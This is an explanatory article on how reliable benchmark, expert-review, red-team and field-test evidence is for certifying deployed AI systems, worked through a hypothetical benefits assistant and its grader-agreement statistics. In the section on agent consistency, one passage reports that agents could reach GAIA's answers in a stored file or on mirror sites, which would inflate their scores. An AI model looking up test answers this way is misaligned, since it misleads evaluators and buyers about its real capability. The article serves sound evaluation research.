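# Reliability of single-method evaluations in certifying deployed AI systems

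## What a certificate claims and what a test can show

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a named product meets stated requirements. A regulator can ask for one before an AI system goes on sale, and a public agency can ask for one before buying it. Often the evidence is of a single kind, such as a benchmark score, the opinion of experts who read some outputs, or a report from people who tried to break the system. Psychometricians, who study how to measure people with tests, have long worked on how far one such result supports a claim about everyday use. Many of their tools also apply to AI systems.

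### Certificates, declarations and purchases

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. It defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. Testing means determining a characteristic of the object by a set procedure, and is one of several activities within conformity assessment, along with inspection and audit. After the testing, someone reviews whether the results are adequate and decides whether they demonstrate fulfilment before anyone issues a statement. A test score is therefore only an input to the decision.

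The name of the statement depends on who issues it. A supplier's own statement is a declaration. A statement from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product is a certification. ISO/IEC has no special word for a buyer's statement, though it includes central government procurement organisations among its examples of assessors with a user's interest. In public purchasing, the buyer's equivalent is acceptance. The agency writes its requirements into a tender, checks the product against them, and accepts or refuses it. It reasons from evidence to decision as a certifier does, but without the certifier's independence. A certificate has a scope, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it, for instance when the product no longer meets the requirements.

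Many certificates cover how an organisation manages its work rather than a product. According to *What is certification?* (2021), from the IAF, a former international association for accreditation, people most often associate certification with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, which are both management standards. A vendor could hold both and still sell an assistant that gives wrong answers.

### The benefits assistant

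In a hypothetical case, a public agency wants to buy an assistant that answers questions about who qualifies for benefits, how much they get and which form to send. The agency requires at least 95% of the assistant's answers to be acceptable in use. The vendor reports that 386 of 400 test answers, or 96.5%, were acceptable. The answers came from one run of the test with one wording of the prompt, and one grader marked them.

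The result clears the requirement by six answers. Before asking whether six is enough, the agency needs to know what produced the 400 answers, because "the assistant" could mean the model or the whole system. The model is the trained network. The system is what people use, which includes the model, its standing instructions, a search component that fetches benefit rules, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps tools that look up a claim. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), illustrates the difference with invented facts. A general-purpose model may make up a historical event, while a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy. A strong leaderboard score for the model does not show whether the system will fail once it has to handle local data, filters and long conversations.

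The claim also covers who will use the system and in what setting. A test question might read "What is the savings limit for housing benefit?", while a claimant might type only "they stopped my money". If the vendor tested the bare model on tidy questions, it measured the 96.5% on a different system from the one the agency is buying, and for different users.

### Four ways of testing

In an automated benchmark, the system answers a fixed set of questions and a program, often another language model, scores the answers. The test is cheap to repeat and applies the same criteria to every product. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. For the agency, a program can check that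 an answer gives the right amount and form number, but it will have more trouble detecting that the answer left out the one exception that applies to the person asking. Scores can also be too high if the questions were in the system's training data. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 announcement of draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends the method particularly where time, expertise or money is short, but says it "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

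Expert review, in which specialists (here, benefits caseworkers) read and judge the outputs, would catch the missing exception. Singapore AISI regards human evaluation as the most reliable option, in the everyday sense of the word, but hard to scale, so a review usually covers few answers. Experts may also disagree with each other, and that disagreement needs to be measured. Because caseworkers already know the rules, they can approve a correct paragraph that a claimant would misread, and the review would not reveal the problem.

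In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail. In its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) instructed red teamers to reveal vulnerabilities and get the guardrails to fail, for example by drawing out driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. A successful attempt shows that a failure is possible and how someone can cause it, which a benchmark of ordinary questions may never do. Red teaming can't supply a failure rate, because the testers are trying to cause failures. If they succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, that reflects their skill and persistence as much as the system, and ordinary claimants will ask different things. When a red team finds no failures, another team, or the same team with more time, might still find some.

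A field test measures the system with its intended users, in or close to normal conditions. In the same pilot, NIST told field testers to plan a meal or a trip and to keep exchanging messages until they felt they had what they needed. Of the four methods, only this one shows what people type and what they do with a reply they half understand. The pilot's questionnaire also asked users to rate accuracy on a seven-point scale, but a claimant who receives a confident wrong figure has no reason to rate it low, so someone who knows the rules still has to grade the transcripts. Short field tests also miss rare failures and any changes in the system after the test ends. In a later report on monitoring, NIST (2026) argues for measuring systems after deployment, partly because they drift.

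### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when graders, runs, questions or laboratories change. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Engineers often use "reliability" to mean how rarely a product breaks down, but that is a different quantity. It is the failure rate, the share of real uses in which the system does something unacceptable.

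The classical model in psychometrics splits an observed score $X$ into two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

$T$, the true score, is the average that the same system would get over endless repetitions of the same testing procedure. $E$ is the error in this particular repetition: a lenient grader, a lucky run, an easy batch of questions. By definition $E$ averages zero over the repetitions. Across a group of systems, $T$ and $E$ are uncorrelated, so the variances add, and the reliability coefficient is the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences between systems:

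$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The coefficient depends on the group tested as well as the test. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for medical educators, notes that it tends to be lower when the people tested resemble each other. The same would hold for five assistants that all score between 95% and 97%. A buyer assessing one product cares more about the size of $E$ near the pass mark, the lowest score it accepts. For the agency, an error of two percentage points is eight answers in 400, and the vendor's score is six answers above the pass mark.

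Machine learning uses a similar model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes empirical error, the average error on the test items, from expected error, the average over endless new items from the same source. Empirical error is a good estimate of expected error if the model being tested had no access to the test items, the items were drawn independently from one source, and there are enough of them.

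The name "true score" is misleading, because $T$ need not measure anything the buyer cares about. Suppose the vendor's answer key predates a change in the rent allowance. Graders who work from the key will all agree, and the score will barely change from run to run, so $E$ is tiny and reliability is excellent. Yet the assistant still gets credit for quoting last year's allowance. Repeating the test would only reproduce the mistake, because a mistake that is the same in every run is part of $T$.

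The blood test for prostate-specific antigen, an example Cook and Hatala use, is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Yet by 2016 it had lost wide support as a screening test. Antigen levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers the test does find often doesn't improve the outcome. Doctors still use the test to follow patients after treatment. Because the same measurement can support one use and not another, validity belongs to a conclusion and a use rather than to a test.

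A score that varies widely between graders can't support much of any conclusion, so evaluators check reliability early. Even when the score is reliable, they still have to make most of the argument for the conclusion.

### Kane's chain of inferences

The psychometrician Michael Kane gave that argument its usual form. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he proposes that anyone who relies on a score should first write out the inferences that lead from the test responses to the intended use, along with the assumptions behind each, and then ask how plausible they are. Cook and Hatala list four such inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

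| Link | What has to hold for the benefits assistant | Which method supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from outputs to a score | Answers marked acceptable really are right under current rules | Expert review; an automated grader once someone has checked it against human judgements |
| Generalisation: from the score to similar questions | Another 400 questions of the same kind, another run or another grader would give about the same result | Automated benchmark, because repeats are cheap; repeated expert grading |
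| Extrapolation: from similar questions to real use | Claimants' own questions on the agency's site get acceptable answers about as often | Field test; red teaming can supply evidence against |
| Decision: from performance in use to buying or certifying | 95% is good enough, considering what the errors cost | Field test and red teaming, for how bad the failures are; the agency's own estimate of costs |

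(Readers from machine learning should watch the word "generalisation". As *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, in a validity argument it concerns whether a result holds up in other experimental settings, much like reproducibility, while in machine learning it mainly means a property of the model.)

The vendor's result of 386 out of 400 provides weak evidence for only the first two links. Because there was one grader, we can't tell how a second would have marked the same answers. The test was also run only once, with one wording, so it provides almost no evidence for the rest of the second link. The vendor has offered no evidence for extrapolation.

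That gap can be large even when the new questions look just like the old ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. When another team rebuilt the test set by the original recipe, the same models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about absolute error rates. A ranking might be enough for a buyer choosing between two vendors, but a buyer with a 95% requirement needs the absolute number, and here a drop of two points would make the product fail.

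Tests of people have the same limit. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* uses Kane's four links to assess a test of how well surgical staff set up a surgical robot. Agreement between independent graders supports generalisation, and the use of a working robot partly supports extrapolation. The decision link is the weakest. The study finds the evidence good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them.

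Kane's maxim is that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that someone must first check that the links form a chain. Suppose the vendor's benchmark covers the bare model, and a neighbouring agency has a field test of an earlier release in which caseworkers corrected each reply before sending it. Both studies may be sound, but together they don't support the purchase because they tested different systems. Reynolds's real example is legal research software. Vendors claimed that the way they had built their tools made them free of hallucinations, but a later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

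Reynolds grants that Kane's framework already requires all this. The practical gain is a checklist for comparing each study with the next on the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Separate organisations usually produce AI evidence at separate times, so mismatches are easy to overlook.

### Writing a claim that can fail

The same particulars belong in the claim itself. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, observes that an evaluation which checks a stated claim lends itself to a yes-or-no finding. That only works if the claim is definite. "The assistant answers benefits questions accurately" would survive almost any result. The agency could write this instead:

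> Release 3.2 of the assistant, with the instructions, search index and filters delivered on 1 March, gives an acceptable answer to at least 95% of the English-language questions about housing, disability and unemployment benefits that the public types into the agency's website from April to June. Each answer counts once. An answer is acceptable if a trained caseworker, applying the rules in force that day, would send it without correction.

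A claim this specific can be wrong in many ways. It covers use by members of the public, so a trial with the agency's own staff wouldn't be enough to test it. It covers tasks involving three benefits, so good results on pensions wouldn't support it. It also applies only to a specific release and its components. When the vendor swaps the model in May, the claim will no longer cover the running system, and somebody will have to decide how much to retest.

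The choice of unit can greatly change a reliability figure. If each conversation had four answers and failures were independent, a system with 95% acceptable answers would get through only about 81% of conversations without a bad one ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$). A vendor that counts answers and an agency that counts conversations could therefore both quote 95% while describing systems with very different reliability.

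The 95% requirement applies to the system in use and should be kept separate from the test's pass mark. Setting the pass mark at 95% too means assuming that the system will perform at least as well on the website as in the test. Some failures also need a rule of their own, outside the percentage. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to specify which failures are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and to have any that occur fixed and retested. One such failure might be telling a claimant that they don't need to report a new job.

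The right pass mark depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. A false pass means accepting a system that does not meet the requirement. If the public asks 20,000 questions a month and the true figure is 92%, claimants get 600 more unacceptable answers each month than the 95% requirement allows, and some of them lose money before anyone notices. A false fail means rejecting a system that does meet the requirement. The phone queues then stay as they are, and the agency pays for another tender. In this example the agency considers a false pass worse, so it has to set its pass mark above 95%, by a margin that depends on the size of the test's errors.

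## Checking whether graders agree

The vendor's count of 386 acceptable answers depends on one grader's judgement. An equally qualified person might have accepted 378 of the same 400, which would put the assistant below the agency's 95% requirement. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different graders give the same outputs the same scores. To measure it, the agency needs a second grader and a carefully chosen formula, because the usual formulas give odd results when almost every answer is good.

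### Grading twice

The agency assigns two caseworkers. The steps would be much the same for ten graders, or for a caseworker and an automated grader such as a language model.

1. Write the rubric. It breaks the claim's standard, an answer that a trained caseworker would send without correction, into lines that a grader can mark separately: the amount is right, the form is right, and the answer leaves out no exception that would change the result for the person asking. Each line needs an example that passes and one that only just fails.
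2. Train the graders on answers from outside the test, for which senior staff have already settled the marks.
3. Draw a random sample of the test answers and have both caseworkers grade it blind. Neither sees the other's marks, the vendor's marks or the name of the product.
4. Compute agreement, overall and for each line of the rubric.
5. Go through the disagreements one at a time and write down a cause for each. Someone misread the answer, or the rubric has a gap, or the benefit rules themselves allow two readings.
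6. Revise the rubric and regrade every answer that the change could affect. Then measure agreement again on a fresh sample. Two people who have just argued over twenty answers will agree about those twenty, however bad the rubric is.

The agency has both caseworkers grade all 400 answers because the vendor's grader rejected only 14 of them. A random sample of 100 would contain three or four of those rejected answers, too few to show whether graders agree about failures.

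### One set of marks, four figures

The two caseworkers' marks come out like this:

| | Second caseworker accepts | Second caseworker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First caseworker accepts | 376 | 10 |
| First caseworker rejects | 10 | 4 |

Each of them accepts 386 answers, the same total as the vendor's grader. Anyone who compared only the totals would conclude the graders agree perfectly.

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which both give the same mark. Here it is $P_o = 380/400 = 95\%$. That sounds high, but two people who each rejected 14 answers at random would also agree most of the time, simply because they would both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It estimates the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, from how often each grader uses each mark, and reports how much of the remaining room the graders fill:

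$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Both caseworkers accept 96.5% and reject 3.5%, so $P_e = 0.965^2 + 0.035^2 \approx 0.932$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.950 - 0.932}{1 - 0.932} \approx 0.26$$

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different allowance for chance. It is based on the assumptions that graders guess only on answers they find hard, and that lopsided marks indicate few hard answers. With two categories, the allowance is $P_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of answers the graders accept. Here that is $2 \times 0.965 \times 0.035 \approx 0.068$, so AC1 is about 0.95.

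A vendor could truthfully report an AC1 of 0.95 and a critic a kappa of 0.26 for the same 400 answers, because the two measures allow for chance agreement differently. When both graders accept the same share of answers, the two allowances add up to 100%. As failures get rarer, kappa's allowance rises towards 100% and AC1's falls towards zero. The gap would disappear if failures were common. For example, if the graders both accepted 190 answers, both rejected 190 and still disagreed on 20, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.90.

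Neither coefficient is about failures in particular, and a certificate mostly concerns how rare those are. For that, the agency can compute agreement on failures, which is twice the joint rejections divided by all the rejections that either grader made:

$$\frac{2 \times 4}{14 + 14} \approx 29\%$$

When one caseworker rejects an answer, the other also rejects it about 29% of the time, compared with 97% for acceptances. Both caseworkers rejected the same four answers, while random marking would produce about 0.5 joint rejections on average, so they do share some idea of what a bad answer is. But they agree on bad answers much less than "95% agreement" suggests.

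These coefficients are calculated from very few answers, so the 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, from roughly 0.04 to 0.48. The report should include this interval and the four counts, from which a reader can compute any of the coefficients.

### Choosing a coefficient

Kappa suits two graders who mark the same answers into categories. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, recommends Krippendorff's alpha for messier designs. It allows any number of graders, gaps where somebody skipped an answer, and ordered or numerical scales on which a near miss counts for less than a wide one. Alpha compares observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance $D_e$:

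$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the example it is also about 0.26. (James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two graders and no gaps. They are close here because both caseworkers reject equally often. Alpha pools everyone's marks to work out chance, so the two drift apart when one grader is stricter.)

For numerical scores, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the reliability coefficient of classical test theory applied to graders, and it comes in two main versions:

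$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The extra term, $\sigma^2_{\text{graders}}$, is the variance that comes from some graders being stricter than others. Suppose one caseworker scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second always scores one point lower, so they rank the answers identically and consistency is 1.0, but absolute agreement is about 0.77. With a pass mark of 3, the first caseworker passes three answers and the second passes two. Consistency is enough for choosing between two products that the same people grade, but a fixed pass mark requires absolute agreement. If only one person will grade the real test,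 the agency should use the ICC for a single grader, since the ICC for an average of several is higher.

| Measure | When to use it | In the example | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Always, with the counts | 95% | High almost automatically when one mark dominates |
| Agreement on failures | Accept-or-reject marks with rare failures | 29% | Depends on a handful of answers |
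| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, same answers, categories | 0.26 | Drops when failures are rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several graders, missing marks or ordered scales | 0.26 | Drops when failures are rare |
| Gwet's AC1 | Beside kappa when one mark dominates | 0.95 | Can stay high while graders disagree on most failures |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores, for ranking products | – | Ignores a strict or lenient grader |
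| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores against a pass mark | – | Drops when the things scored are nearly alike |

Many papers label ranges of kappa with terms such as "fair" or "substantial". James notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted. One reason, shown in the example, is that the same rate of disagreement can give a kappa of 0.26 or 0.90, depending on how many failures the test contains.

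### The grading rule decides the result

The agency's claim refers to what "a trained caseworker" would send, which is ambiguous when two caseworkers mark the answers. If both must accept an answer, the assistant scores 376 out of 400, or 94%, and fails the requirement. If either is enough, it scores 396, or 99%, and passes. Both results come from the same marks, so the agency has to write the rule into the claim before anyone sees the marks.

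A sensible rule is to send the splits to a senior caseworker. The assistant then reaches 95% if the senior caseworker accepts at least four of the 20, though the pass mark should be higher than that. This rule leaves the 376 jointly accepted answers unchecked, so the senior caseworker should also check a random sample of them. If 2% of the 376 were wrong, the count would fall by seven or eight answers, more than the six-answer margin in the vendor's result.

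### How far experts agree

Experts can agree surprisingly little when they have no set rules for scoring. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then took two proposals at a time and checked whether a researcher preferred the same one as the two researchers in the other pair, whom he or she had not talked to. This is a better test than agreement within a pair, because talking would raise that agreement anyway.

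Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After discussion, agreement across all judgements was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had both discussed and marked as strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. Estimated agreement on those pairs is 77%. Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional figure of 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had another researcher who had scored both proposals.

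A benefits test can't use this filter, because claimants will still ask the hard questions and the certificate is supposed to cover them, even though dropping the answers that caseworkers felt unsure about would raise agreement. Caseworkers should find it easier to agree than the researchers did anyway, because most benefits questions have an answer in the rules. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. That seems fair, and it also applies to caseworkers who have to grade 400 answers in an afternoon.

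Language models did worse than the researchers on the same 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were then among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. One cause that Baig and colleagues identified was sensitivity to order, which is easy to test for in any automated grader. Swapping two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Another cause, which is harder to spot, was that the models dwelt on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite the rubric's instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question from the models' instructions, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

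### Automated graders

An automated grader would let the agency grade thousands of answers instead of 400. The closest evidence on grading advice to the public comes from mental health. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 counselling conversations, each with one human reply and nine written by different models. Three experts with psychiatric training scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing who had written it, and four language models did the same. The comparison leaves out any scores a model would have given its own replies. The agency should likewise avoid a grader built on the same model as the assistant.

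On guidance (concrete next steps), the models ranked the nine systems much as the experts did, with consistency of 0.85 to 0.95. Their absolute agreement with the experts was lower. GPT-4o's was 0.48, because its scores averaged 4.43 while the experts' averaged 3.66. If the experts set a pass mark of 4, GPT-4o could pass systems that they would fail.

For safety and relevance, three of the four model graders had absolute agreement of only 0.12 to 0.28, while the fourth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 0.60 and 0.74. Badawi and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet grade safety reliably. The figures support caution, but agreement on safety was low partly because the experts rated the nine systems so similarly. Their average safety scores all lay between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, so even a small grading error can outweigh the real differences, much as rare failures pull down kappa. For example,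 o4-mini scored safety only a quarter of a point higher than the experts on average, yet its agreement was 0.12. The study also computes these coefficients on each system's average over 1,000 conversations, so they don't show how often a model and an expert would disagree about a single reply, which is what matters when each answer passes or fails.

Another approach is to change an answer in a known way and check whether the grade responds as it should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research institute RAND that automates this. The tool adds blank lines, paraphrases the text or pads it out, none of which should affect the grade. It also rewrites answers so that the correct verdict flips. Dev and colleagues tested four models as graders. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, each grader gave the expected verdict between 60% and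 79% of the time on average. They call this robust, which is generous for accept-or-reject decisions. On one of the two benchmarks, the graders caught on average only half of the cases where the correct verdict had flipped. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the graders' averages ranged from 37% to 53%. Each benchmark contributed only ten original items, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and newer models may do better. The agency could test its own grader this way at little expense. It could take fifty answers, reformat some, put a wrong savings limit in others, and count how many grades come out right.

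In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first test whether a model's scores stay stable under trivial changes to the grading instructions, such as a typo, an extra line break or a synonym. They compare the model with human graders only if it passes. The order matters because if an extra line break can change the grades, agreement with people under one exact wording is partly luck.

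### Statistics that don't measure the grader

Comparing an automated grader with people is slow, so evaluators are tempted to use statistics computed from the grader's own marks. Zhu (2026) shows how this can go wrong in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using 210 short science answers, each built with a ten-line checklist so that the right mark for every line was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and returned usable marks for 180. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a checklist's lines rank the answers, was 0.5223 on those marks.

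A perfect grader would have looked at least as poor by this measure, because KR-20 was only 0.5231 on the error-free marks. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed in quality. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at its measured 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing that spread. The same objection applies to a reliability coefficient that Choi and colleagues use as one of their measures. They take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to grade, but Zhu points out that the value also depends on which samples the model scored.

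The rate of each kind of error, measured against known correct marks, does describe the grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and refused credit for 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all its mistakes were lenient, so using it at a pass mark would let through too many answers. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so it would be worth spending an afternoon rewriting them.

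### When graders agree and are wrong

Suppose the assistant's true figure is 92%, so that 32 of the 400 answers are unacceptable. A lenient grader accepts all 368 good answers and 18 of the bad ones, for a total of 386, exactly the vendor's result. This grader is right on 382 of the 400 answers, or 95.5%, which would look excellent in a vendor's report. A second grader with the same blind spot would give identical marks, so kappa would be 1 even though the result was a false pass.

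If the agency knows the grader's error rates, it can undo the distortion. Let $a$ be the share of answers the grader accepts, $f$ the share of unacceptable answers it wrongly accepts, and $r$ the share of acceptable answers it wrongly rejects. The true share of acceptable answers $p$ satisfies $a = p(1-r) + (1-p)f$, so

$$p = \frac{a - f}{1 - r - f}$$

With $a = 0.965$, $f = 18/32$ and $r = 0$, this gives back 92%. In practice, the agency estimates $f$ from the bad answers it has found. With 18 out of 32, the 95% interval for $f$ is about 0.39 to 0.72, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 88% to 94%. The agency could get a tighter estimate by planting errors in good answers, though these may be easier to catch than the assistant's own errors.

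Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Dev and colleagues tested AI models as graders on 16 doctored transcripts of AI agents and 16 corrected ones. The best panel of three models was right 90.6% of the time, no better than the best single model. Caseworkers who trained together are likely to share some mistakes too.

Graders can agree closely even when the rating scale doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions, most with five response options, about each of several thousand social media comments. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, which most readers would consider good. But a statistical model of the responses showed that the steps between the options were out of order, so a higher option did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment. The same question had worked better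 with human raters after researchers reduced it to two options. Graders may likewise be unable to distinguish five grades of "acceptable" in a rubric.

### Disagreements worth keeping

Some disagreements between graders come from mistakes, and others from real differences in judgement. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 6% came from confusing text, and 5% from uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt. Better training and clearer instructions could fix most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Pushing researchers to agree on those would only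 hide the fact that experts are divided.

Benefits rules can also leave room for judgment. A claimant who misses an appointment may keep the payment if there was "good cause", and two careful caseworkers can differ on whether a cancelled bus counts. If the assistant tells the claimant that it definitely does, one caseworker would send the answer and the other wouldn't. Rewriting the rubric so that both must accept the answer would raise kappa, but claimants would still get different decisions from different caseworkers. A better rubric line would require the assistant to tell the claimant that the decision is up to the caseworker.

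Suppose the agency reviews its 20 splits and finds that 15 come from slips or gaps in the rubric. It regrades those 15 and judges eight acceptable and seven unacceptable. The other five involve rules that can be read two ways, so the agency marks them as contested. The totals are now 384 acceptable answers, 11 unacceptable and five contested. The score is 96% if every contested answer counts as a failure and 97.25% if none does. Before the review, it could have been anywhere from 94% to 99%.

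## Repeating the test: other runs, versions and laboratories

The agency now knows how far two caseworkers agree about 400 answers, but the assistant gave those answers only once. It might answer the same questions differently on a repeat, and the agency can check this by asking them again on the same day. The test might also give a different verdict by luck, even though the assistant is exactly as good as before. To learn how likely that is, the agency has to consider fresh questions. Finally, by the time the public uses the assistant, it may no longer be the system that the vendor tested, and only a rerun weeks or months later would show the change.

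### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two AI agents each complete 90% of their tasks on average. Agent A fails the same tenth of the tasks on every run, while Agent B has a 10% chance of failing any task each time it tries. An evaluator can't distinguish the two agents from a single run.

Running each task five times can distinguish two agents that both score about 90% on a single run. Agent A completes the same 90% of the tasks in all five runs. Agent B has a 90% chance of completing any given task on each run, so it completes only about 59% of the tasks all five times ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Evaluators call this figure pass^5. They also use pass@5, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in five runs, which is nearly 100% for agent B ($1 - 0.1^5 = 99.999\%$). A vendor of agent B could therefore quote 59%, 90% or nearly 100%, depending on the measure.

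Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that agent A is easier to manage once someone knows where it fails. If the tenth it gets wrong is questions about couples' savings, the agency can send those to a caseworker. Until someone finds the pattern, the same claimants get a wrong answer however often they ask. With agent B, two neighbours in identical circumstances may get different answers, and neither can tell which is right.

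### How consistent real agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured where real agents fall between these extremes. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve web searches and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each agent five times on every task at fixed settings. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the tools returned. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness to such changes, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and how much harm the failures do. They call all of this "reliability", a much wider use of the word than the psychometric one.

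The outcome consistency metric distinguishes agent A from agent B. A task that an agent completes in a share $q$ of its runs scores $(2q - 1)^2$, and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one that it completes in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Agent A would score 1, and agent B would average about 0.71 over five runs.

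The real agents' outcome consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models, which is fair if identical requests should get identical results. But the most accurate agent in the study, which completes 80% of its tasks, scores 0.85, whereas an agent with an 80% chance of completing each task would average 0.49. The most accurate agent evidently fails many of the same tasks each time, so it is more like agent A than agent B. An agent can also score high by consistently failing most of its tasks, as the least accurate one does. It completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80.

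Rewording the instructions made more difference than technical faults did. When the wording changed but the meaning didn't, the most robust agent kept 96% of its original accuracy and the least robust kept 76%. The benefits vendor used only one wording of the prompt, so its 96.5% figure doesn't measure the effect of rewording.

The first version of the study covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The final version adds newer models and corrects the formula for outcome consistency. The old formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so agent B would have scored 0.59 instead of 0.71. Princeton University also found that agents could access GAIA's answers in a file stored beside the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up these answers will appear both accurate and consistent.

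Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. It's hard to compare progress on two such different scales. The worst agent's overall reliability score is 0.69 and the best one's is 0.87. The best agent therefore falls short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the worst, and that difference doesn't seem small. The more telling result is that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the study, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Newer models have since replaced both. The study also ran each benchmark with only one agent framework, and one task out of 26 is worth almost four percentage points. The agency can use the study's method but shouldn't rely on its numbers.

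### Why identical requests get different answers

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and the results still varied.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the sums inside the model. The difference is tiny, but if "may" and "will" are almost equally likely as the next word, it can determine whether the model writes "you may keep your payment" or "you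 will keep your payment". The rest of the answer can then differ too, because each word depends on the words before it.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight openly available models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, then sent each model the same request again. All the runs returned the same set of items for only 35 of 127 combinations of model and prompt. The average overlap between two runs (items on both lists, divided by items on either) ranged from 39% to 96% across models. This comparison is strict because it counts one rule under two different labels as two items, but relabelling explained only about a fifth of the disagreement. More often, the lists had different numbers or kinds of items.

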